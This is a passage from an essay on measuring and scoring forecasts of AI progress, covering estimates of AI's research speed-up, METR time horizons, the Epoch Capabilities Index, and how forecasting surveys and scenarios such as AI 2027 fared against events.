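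A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is still good evidence that something changed quickly. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders had done the rating. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to let independent evaluators work inside it and monitor such figures.

Anthropic has also judged the overall speed-up directly. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, put the acceleration "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI, and found it mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company's August risk report described research as significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast. This is the closest any company has come to publishing the quantity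 that forecasters predict. But Kwa points out that Anthropic has not published its method, and "not yet twice" is only an upper limit on the pace of overall progress. If software is half of progress, the limit allows AI to have multiplied the pace of software progress by 1.2 or by 2.8.

### Trends in what AI can do

Graders can also measure what the models can do. METR's time horizon used to be the most convenient measure, but AI has become too capable for its tasks. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as near the upper end of what METR can measure without new tasks. Forecasts of 20 hours and 200 hours are equally consistent with that result. A grader can score only the probability that each forecaster gave to values above 16 hours, as with a milestone that hasn't arrived by the cut-off date. Other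 tests have the same problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI reaches top scores within months on tests that their designers expected to last for years.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) stays useful for longer because it can add new benchmarks as models approach the maximum score on old ones. The rate of progress it shows has also been steadier. Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by about 15 points a year since spring 2024, nearly twice as fast as before, and data up to September 2026 showed a rise of about 14 points a year.

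AI may be speeding up progress even if the ECI rises at a steady rate. Suppose AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast, and software accounts for half of ordinary progress. Progress as a whole is then 1.25 times as fast, so if the index rises by 15 points in a year, it would have risen by 12 without AI. A forecaster who thinks AI does nothing would say that people alone would have achieved all 15, and the index can't show which view is right.

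The futurist Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, prefers data on how AI companies use their own models. He finds that at OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. He attributes this to real work being messier than benchmark tasks. In his earlier guest post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger to be self-sustaining.

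Naam is right that real tasks are a better test than benchmark tasks. But four months is short, and OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give the AI. If they choose harder ones as the models improve, the success rate for tasks of a given length can stay flat while the models get much better. His data also concern how much AI can do by itself, and a model that fails at week-long projects can still save researchers hours every day.

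### What caused a faster trend

When progress speeds up, AI's help is only one possible reason. A company might have bought more chips, hired more people, paid for better training data or found a new training method. A few good models in a row can also look like a faster trend.

METR tried to separate these causes in a report on Anthropic in autumn 2026. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the report's main conclusions. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration of late 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration. Woodhouse's personal newsletter, *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, reports that Anthropic has acknowledged its pace could be twice what it was in 2024–2025.

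If both figures are right and apply to the same acceleration, a grader can estimate the multiplier. If the earlier pace is 1, the current pace is 2, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI would therefore be speeding up overall progress by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.67. So progress could have doubled since 2024–2025 without meeting Anthropic's threshold, which requires AI itself to double the pace. This estimate depends heavily on METR's guess.

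| Share of the increase caused by AI | Overall speed-up from AI | Multiplier if software is half of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 2.3 |
| 100% | 2 | 3 |

METR's analysis is the best attempt so far to explain a change in pace, because METR had access to Anthropic's data. But outsiders can't check it, because the report relies on unpublished data and on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which differs from the public one. Many forecasters moved their dates earlier after reading the report. TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction but asked whether the exact points on one graph had really influenced them that much, when the companies had been describing the same trend for months.

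### An audit of the public evidence

Most forecasters have only public data. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined how well that data supports their forecasts. He had set out to forecast AI milestones himself but concluded that he couldn't without strong extra assumptions. He then compiled the public record up to 12 August 2026 for 62 AI systems, 27 closed (available only through their developers) and 35 open-weight (free to download).

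Only seven of the 62 systems in the sample had both a published estimate of their training compute and a METR time horizon. All of the open-weight systems had a compute estimate, but none had a time horizon. Of the closed systems, 26 had a time horizon but only eight had a compute estimate, and none of those eight was released in 2026. A forecaster predicting time horizons from compute therefore has seven data points, mostly from older systems. The gaps also aren't random, because it was the leading companies that stopped publishing.

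Costa's second concern was the effect of changing a test. METR replaced version 1.0 of its time-horizon tests with version 1.1, and seven systems have scores on both. On a log scale, scores rose 1.21 times as steeply on the new version as on the old one, with a confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.39. At that ratio, a horizon that doubled every seven months on the old tests would double every 5.8 months on the new ones for the same systems. Someone who joined the old scores to the new ones could mistake this difference between the tests for faster progress.

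The choice of scale also affects the measured slope. Costa compared six systems on the general-knowledge test MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.98 on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, 1.31 on plain percentages and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale. He estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference in slope would require testing 23 to 31 systems on both versions of a benchmark.

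The evidence also comes from few sources. METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 measurements that Costa counted as substantive. By a standard measure of concentration, the record is only as varied as if 1.85 sources had contributed equally. If METR's tasks make a certain kind of model look more capable than it is, all 52 results will share the error.

Costa chose the systems himself and warns that his percentages describe only this sample. Companies may hold much fuller records. But a grader who uses public data faces the same gaps as a forecaster, and Costa's advice applies to both. He recommends stating which version of a test a forecast refers to and testing some of the same systems on each new version.

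### Scoring 1.5 when the truth is uncertain

Suppose a forecaster gave 1.5 as the median multiplier for 2026, with an 80% interval of 1.25 to 2. Three values for the true multiplier are defensible. METR's trials suggest about 1.1 or slightly less. Kwa's central estimate is 1.7. The multiplier is 3 if Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI caused all of the increase.

The table gives log scores for this forecast and two others, with higher scores being better. Each forecast is treated as a normal distribution over the log of the excess. Its 80% interval runs from half the median excess to twice the median, which makes sigma 0.54.

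| Forecast (80% interval) | If the truth is 1.1 | If the truth is 1.7 | If the truth is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (1.1 to 1.4) | −1.13 | −2.99 | −9.37 |
| 1.5 (1.25 to 2) | −4.73 | −0.50 | −3.59 |
| 2.5 (1.75 to 4) | −12.84 | −1.30 | −0.45 |

Each forecaster scores best under one of the three values. The forecast of 1.5 can look excellent or poor depending on the value, and its best and worst scores differ by more than forecasters' scores do in many real comparisons.

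A grader could average each forecast's score over the possible true rates. If the grader gives a 30% chance to 1.1, 50% to 1.7 and 20% to 3, the forecast of 1.5 scores best, with an average of −2.39, compared with −3.70 for 1.2 and −4.59 for 2.5. If the grader instead gives them chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, the forecast of 1.2 scores best. So the ranking depends on the grader's opinion, and a forecaster who knows that opinion can score better by predicting it.

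If the grader has one measurement with a known random error, it is better to widen each forecast by that error before scoring. Say the measured multiplier is 1.7 and the measured excess is typically off by a factor of about 2.2 (a standard deviation of 0.8 on the log scale). Each forecast's sigma becomes

√(0.54² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.97

The forecast of 1.5 still wins, but its lead over 2.5 shrinks from 0.80 to 0.25. This smaller lead is reasonable, since an imprecise measurement is weak evidence about who was right. Allowing for imprecision doesn't correct a bias such as exaggerated survey answers, because a bias shifts every measurement in the same direction.

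The rate may also remain uncertain after the period in question has passed. After publishing *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project revised even its estimate of the multiplier at the start of the scenario.

### What a resolvable question would specify

Nobody can resolve a question about "the multiplier in 2027" unless it specifies the company, the period and the comparison. A usable version might read: "Averaged over 2027, how many times faster did the company with the highest ECI score on 1 January improve its software than it would have if its staff had used no AI released after 2024 to help with research?"

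The question would also have to specify a measurement method. Evaluators working inside the company could randomly assign some small projects to run without recent AI for a month. The company would choose the projects before the random assignment and finish all of them. The evaluators could also ask managers, as METR recommends, how much more valuable their teams' work was because of AI, and combine the two results using a formula published in advance. The formula would have to specify the labour exponent.

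Organisers who can't get that access could ask forecasters to predict the measurements instead. For example, "What will be the median answer to METR's value question in March 2027?" is easy to resolve, and METR's respondents have already forecast 2.5x. But this tests whether forecasters can predict how much people will believe AI helps, which may be easier than predicting how much it does help.

The rules should specify beforehand how to handle inconclusive evidence. The evaluators could report a range instead of a single value, and the grader could score the probability each forecaster gave to that range. For a range of 1.4 to 2.2, the probability would be 61% for the forecast of 1.5, 33% for 2.5 and 10% for 1.2.

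## Surveys and tournaments that have been scored

Nobody can yet resolve a question about the progress multiplier, so organisers of surveys and tournaments who want to compare many forecasters ask about things with published results, such as benchmark scores and company revenue. Several of these surveys and tournaments have now resolved. Forecasters in the earliest ones badly underestimated AI, but later errors have gone in both directions.

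### The first benchmark contests

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people forecast the best score AI would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The table gives the first year's results.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
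| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with images altered to fool the AI | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened, and the forecasters had not expected AI to pass 50% until 2025.

Hypermind limited how wide some distributions could be, which may have made the intervals too narrow. But Steinhardt had also paid a separate group of experienced forecasters, who faced no such limit, to predict the MATH score for 2026. The June 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast.

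The size of the MATH error depended on the release of one model, Minerva. It raised the best score from 7% to 50%, and its results came out on the day the forecasts resolved. If they had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. A benchmark score on a fixed date can therefore depend as much on one company's release schedule as on the year's progress.

Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the second year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that by June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. He judged that the combined forecast on Metaculus had done slightly better than his own. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution. Their median for MMLU had been 72.5% in July 2022, when Steinhardt calculated that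 combining the strengths of two existing models would give 74.2%.

He also changed his mind about machine-learning researchers. After the first year, he thought, based on informal conversations, that they would have underestimated progress even more than the Hypermind forecasters did. In the second year, he ranked AI experts from a separate tournament above that tournament's superforecasters. He suggested that experts who register forecasts may be better forecasters than those who don't, and that people think harder about a formal forecast than about a casual remark.

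The second-year ranking rested on indirect evidence, because the separate tournament had asked about 2024, which was still in the future. Steinhardt used newer Metaculus forecasts in place of the outcomes. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. Both chances would have been about 5% if Metaculus had agreed with the two groups' forecasts.

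### Experts against superforecasters

Steinhardt borrowed from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear war. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

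| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four, and the superforecasters were further off each time. The four results are not independent, since better language models help with all of them.

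Across all the resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, although the AI questions alone would make experts look like better forecasters in general. Experts predicted faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $3.50 from experts and $4.50 from superforecasters. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had expected 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million.

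In both groups, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suited both rules. On AI benchmarks, where scores rose sharply, predicting no change would have failed badly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but showed no sign of beating the rule of extending the trend.

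### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest asked people to forecast the coming year. It recruited most of the 421 respondents through its monthly AI newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

The respondents were not typical of AI researchers or of the public. Of the 73% who claimed professional or academic experience in AI, four in five had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

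The last column of the table gives the pace ratio for the survey's medians. A value above 1 means respondents expected too little change.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
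| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.5 (log scale) |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.11 |

The starting values for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include scores from OpenAI's o3 model, which appeared while the survey was open. The pace ratio would be 0.78 if the starting value for SWE-bench were the earlier score of 55%.

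The benchmark results also have flaws. The RE-Bench figure comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from the beginning and end of the year are hard to compare.

On Cybench, many respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because a model that is good at hacking invites scrutiny. Others expected the test to be hard and did not extrapolate from earlier scores. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected companies to train hard for the test because they often advertise their results on it. Some also expected scores to climb quickly towards the maximum, as they often do once models start to do well on a benchmark.

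Epoch AI was most struck by how far respondents underestimated revenue. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the companies' combined revenue was already about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point, so the old figure can account for about half of the error on a log scale. Epoch AI puts more weight on the growth rate, because many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling from $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, but revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

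Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. Their median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, did not resolve because OpenAI dropped that category.

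### Medians and the people behind them

A survey median can fall between the forecasts of two groups and match neither. On FrontierMath, the overall median of 40% was almost exactly right. The median among people who answered before o3 was around 30% below the result, and the median among those who answered afterwards was around 10% above it, so the two errors largely cancelled out. The later respondents had better information, but many overreacted to it.

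An accurate median also doesn't show how wide people's intervals were. The survey let respondents add an 80% interval to each forecast, and roughly a third of those who answered a question did so.

| Question | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% of 132 |
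| Revenue | 57.7% of 111 |
| Public concern | 73.0% of 111 |

The median forecast was off by 0.7 points on FrontierMath and 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, but a larger share of intervals contained the SWE-bench result.

Over all seven questions, about 77% of the intervals contained the result. That is close to 80%, but it doesn't show that the typical respondent was well calibrated, because very wide intervals from some people can offset very narrow ones from others. The 906 intervals also cover only seven outcomes, so a different result for AI revenue could have changed the scoring of 111 intervals at once.

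AI Futures Project staff also took part, and three chose to be named. According to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413 ranked forecasters, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Lifland stayed anonymous because he decided how questions resolved and chose the scoring method. The three named forecasters did especially well on Cybench, where they expected more progress than most participants did, and on public concern, where they expected less change. Kokotajlo and Larsen did worst on RE-Bench, where they expected too much progress.

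These are good results, and they are some evidence of skill because the forecasts were recorded beforehand. But colleagues who share a view of AI tend to be right or wrong together, so their three high places are weaker evidence than three independent successes would be. A high rank one year also doesn't guarantee good forecasts the next. Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey, but soon concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her time-horizon forecast for 2026 was too low.

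### Short and long timelines scored about the same

Epoch AI split respondents into those who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 and those who expected this later. On the five benchmarks, the first group had a mean score of −0.014 and the second had a mean of +0.059 (higher is better). Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

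People with short timelines tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI to be decades away if they think benchmarks leave out most of what makes a worker useful. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is several decades away. A large part of their disagreement is about how much benchmark scores show.

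Benchmark results can't settle that disagreement, however accurately anyone predicts them. Suppose one view implies a median Cybench score of 65% and the other 60%, both with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 15 points. The actual score of 82% favours the first view by a factor of only about 1.5. A reader who began with even odds should now give the first view a 61% probability, even though the result surprised both sides. If the two views implied the same distribution, the result shouldn't change the reader's odds.

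The AI Futures Project notes that it would be naive to conclude that the world is on track for human-level AI in 2030 just because respondents, whose median was 2030, were about right on benchmarks. Respondents with later dates scored equally well, so the same reasoning would also put the world on track for a later year.

Similarly, in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. This is weaker evidence about AI timelines than the AI Digest result because the questions covered many subjects besides AI. Still, the short-range scores in neither exercise give a reason to trust one side's long-range view over the other's.

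Questions on which the two sides expect different answers would be more informative. Revenue may be one, since people who doubt benchmarks often say that AI will be slow to become useful. Even a group with unusually short timelines expected only about half the actual revenue. High revenue shows that customers find AI valuable, but it doesn't show that AI can do research by itself.

### The expert panel

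The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders, superforecasters and members of the public. Some questions are repeated, so the results can show how the same people change their minds.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists forecast the longest task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, as measured by METR's time horizon. The best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

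| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Median year for 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast. The experts' median would be right only if the horizon grew by just 10% or so over the rest of the year. It looks too low as well, though the forecasts haven't resolved and METR's tasks are close to the limit of what they can measure.

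The experts' two medians also imply an oddly sharp slowdown. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend. Growth from there to 8 hours takes about 1.2 doublings, so if it happened in 2030, each doubling would take between 29 and 39 months. The superforecasters' medians imply a milder slowdown, to between 10 and 20 months. Medians from different questions need not describe one person's expectations, so some of the slowdown may come from combining answers. Even so, experts who followed the recent trend for 2026 seem not to have extended it much beyond that year.

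The panel had also underestimated progress a few months earlier. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating how fast the best AI systems improve.

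A reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that the benchmark set had only 15 hard problems. The top four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems between them, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 5 out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%, so luck may explain much of the jump. But forecasters were asked to predict the best score, and they should have expected the best of many noisy results to be high. The small sample weakens the case that AI made a large leap, but the forecast was still too low.

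### The panel's dates for AGI

News reports can easily omit a condition in the panel's long-range forecasts. The panellists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, the AI would have to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

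The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The experts' numbers imply an unconditional median of about 2057, seven years later than their conditional median of 2050, because the experts gave a 20% chance that AGI does not arrive before 2100. The chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional probability has to be 62.5%, which a straight line between 2050 and 2065 reaches around 2057.

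Differences in wording can shift forecasts by more than the three years that separated the panel's experts from its superforecasters. Sarma and colleagues describe a survey of AI researchers whose median was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Framing the same milestone differently could move answers by 10 to 15 years.

Another question asked panellists for the probabilities that a slow, moderate or rapid scenario would best match reality. An early summary reported their answers as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves, including 28% for slow progress. These are different because someone can think a scenario is the closest of the three while expecting much of it to be wrong. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected to the summary, and the institute agreed to correct it.

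### Whether superforecasters still lag behind experts

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected less AI progress than experts did. In METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), they also gave lower unconditional odds of a large acceleration. In the expert panel in late 2025, they again expected less progress where the two groups disagreed.

By spring 2026, superforecasters on the panel expected AGI, and AI that could do eight-hour tasks, sooner than experts did. Respondents also placed AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century such as electricity. Over nine months, superforecasters raised their average by 0.39 levels, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The superforecasters had started below the experts and still ended slightly below them. A rule that adjusts every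 superforecaster's AI forecast towards faster progress would be out of date.

These comparisons also depend on what each group knew and when. Hypermind's second-year forecasts closed a month after Steinhardt published his, which makes his lead over them on MMLU more impressive. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the Forecasting Research Institute compares steadily improving AI forecasters with human forecasts it collected once, in 2024.

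### Errors differ by subject

Forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores more often than they have overestimated them, but this pattern does not hold for other measures of AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions from a set that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned. The forecasts showed no overall bias because forecasters predicted too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and research papers, and these errors offset each other. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the value of technology companies, though that could have been chance.

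| Forecasts | Benchmarks | Money and computing | Attention to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's first contest | Too low on three, too high on robustness to altered images | – | – |
| Metaculus tournament | Too low | Too high for computing, perhaps too high for economic indicators | Too high for numbers of papers |
| 2022 risk tournament | Too low | – | – |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | Nearly exact on two, too low on two, too high on one | Much too low for revenue | Too high for public concern |
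| Expert panel | Too low on LiveCodeBench Pro | – | – |

Prieto doubts that all his categories measure AI progress. The computing questions were partly about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before or soon after ChatGPT appeared. Newer evidence on revenue suggests the opposite of his economic result, so forecasters do not consistently overrate AI's economic effects.

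The near-exact median forecasts for 2025 benchmarks may reflect who was surveyed rather than a general improvement among forecasters. AI Digest's respondents had unusually short timelines. The panel recruited more broadly, and its median expert forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was still too low a year later.

Applying a single correction to all AI forecasts would therefore make some of them worse. Doubling the change everyone expected would have improved the 2025 medians for Cybench and revenue but made those for RE-Bench, FrontierMath and public concern much worse. None of the scored questions were about the progress multiplier, so the direction of the forecasting errors is also weak evidence about forecasts of it.

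### The survey for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. It again covers benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, and adds a question about uplift, which is much closer to the progress multiplier than any benchmark. The organisers have not published results, and most questions are about the end of 2026.

One survey question, which asks for the highest ECI score that Epoch AI will report by 31 December, can already be compared with events. In a market with the same wording on the prediction site Manifold, *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, traders have given 17% to scores below 165, 21% to 165–170, 29% to 170–175 and 33% to anything higher, which puts the median near 172. In September, Epoch AI's page on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra listed a score of 167. If the best score keeps rising by about 14 points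 a year, it will also end the year near 172. However, the traders are not the survey's respondents, so their accuracy will not show how accurate the survey's median was.

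## Published forecasts graded against events

The best-known forecasts of AI progress came from people who chose their own questions, not from surveys, and who published their answers as a story, a list of medians or a sentence in a policy paper. Graders can now check at least part of four such records: a story Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, *AI 2027*, Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2025 and 2026, and Anthropic's date for "powerful AI", which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research turned into a series of checkpoints.

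### *What 2026 Looks Like*

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT. He wrote an imagined history of 2022, took it as given while he wrote 2023, and continued this way to 2026, giving almost no probabilities.

He got a good deal right. He predicted that in 2022 companies would train large language models to be chatbots that were fun to talk to but erratic. In 2023, the largest training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and investors would put a lot of money into applications that mostly didn't work yet. For 2024, he predicted a struggle over chips between the United States and China, and a largest training run of about 5 × 10^25 operations, which is close to outside estimates for the largest models of that time. He also expected companies to build agents out of language models, and AI assistants to fulfill their promise in 2026.

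He underestimated some developments and overestimated others. He expected AI to match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already beating most human players in an online league in late 2022. He expected the hype to fade in 2024, but investment was still climbing that year. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into ideological territories, which has not happened on the scale he described.

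Anyone following AI research in August 2021 could have expected some of his successes, such as better chatbots. GPT-3 was already more than a year old, Google had announced a conversational model called LaMDA, and OpenAI had demonstrated a model that wrote code. Researchers had also published evidence that larger models improve predictably. The cost of training and the fight over chips were harder to foresee.

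The difference matters for the score. If Kokotajlo would have given 90% to a claim that came true, and other well-informed people would have given it 80%, his log score is better than theirs by 0.12. If they would have given it 20%, his score is better by 1.50, so one surprising success adds about as much to his lead as thirteen easy ones. Nobody asked such people about these claims in 2021. The nearest comparison is Steinhardt's benchmark contest, which opened the same month and whose forecasters expected far too little progress in mathematics. That suggests Kokotajlo saw where AI was heading better than most forecasters did, although he named no mathematics score to compare with theirs. His story also stops before AI takes over AI research, so it doesn't test his views on the feedback loop.

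### Computing a pace ratio

*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it contains numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared them with events up to early 2026. For each quantity, they divided the change that happened by the change in the scenario. *AI 2027* had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real software problems, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%:

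pace ratio = (74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 2.5/13 ≈ 0.19

One more percentage point would have raised the ratio by 0.08. The prediction also covered only a few months, so a single model release could have changed the grade substantially.

A grader can also compare how long changes took instead of how large they were. OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out. The leading company in the scenario was worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, so its valuation grew about a third as fast as in the scenario. But its annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

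Lifland and Kokotajlo's overall grade was about 65%. They averaged within each category of prediction and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the type of average. When they gave each of the 15 predictions equal weight, the mean was 75% and the median 84%.

The second method gives higher figures because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, which grew mostly on schedule. If those seven had an average ratio of 0.95, the other eight must have averaged about 0.58 to produce a mean of 0.75. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average by category because they are less uncertain about how much compute companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. This is a good reason for someone revising a forecast of AI's arrival, but someone judging the forecasters might disagree, because averaging by category reduces the credit they get for a subject they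 predicted well.

### Two ratios that depend on the starting point

Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software progress, scored much lower than most other measures. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would make software progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The score was low mainly because the authors later lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore close to their original estimate for the start of the scenario.

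Suppose, using invented figures, that the scenario had uplift going from 1.2 to 1.4, and the authors now think it went from 1.05 to 1.2. Measuring from the scenario's starting value gives no progress and a ratio of 0. Measuring from the revised starting value gives a rise of 0.15 instead of 0.2, and a ratio of 0.75. The first ratio correctly shows that AI is behind the scenario, but only the second describes how fast AI is progressing relative to it. The AI Futures Project has acknowledged that "pace" is an awkward word for this measure.

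The time-horizon grade depends on which forecast is used for comparison. By February 2026, METR's 80% time horizon had moved at 0.66 times the speed predicted by the faulty graph that the group had promoted in 2025. This is the right ratio for grading what readers saw in April 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo also tested the underlying model by comparing METR's time horizon with a typical run of the April 2025 version, chosen from the runs in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and found a ratio of 1.04.

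### The August regrade

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the grade to between 70% and 90%. The group had also changed the list of predictions, so the increase doesn't show that AI had begun to catch up with the scenario. The group dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, and began to estimate uplift separately for public and internal models.

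If four measures each have a ratio of 0.8 and SWE-bench has a ratio of 0.19, dropping SWE-bench raises the mean from 0.68 to 0.80. Dropping compute predictions that were on schedule lowers the mean. To find out whether the pace had changed, a grader would have to compute the ratio on both dates for the same items. A forecaster's record should keep old predictions, but it makes sense to drop them when assessing where AI stands now, because a test score from mid-2025 has little bearing on that.

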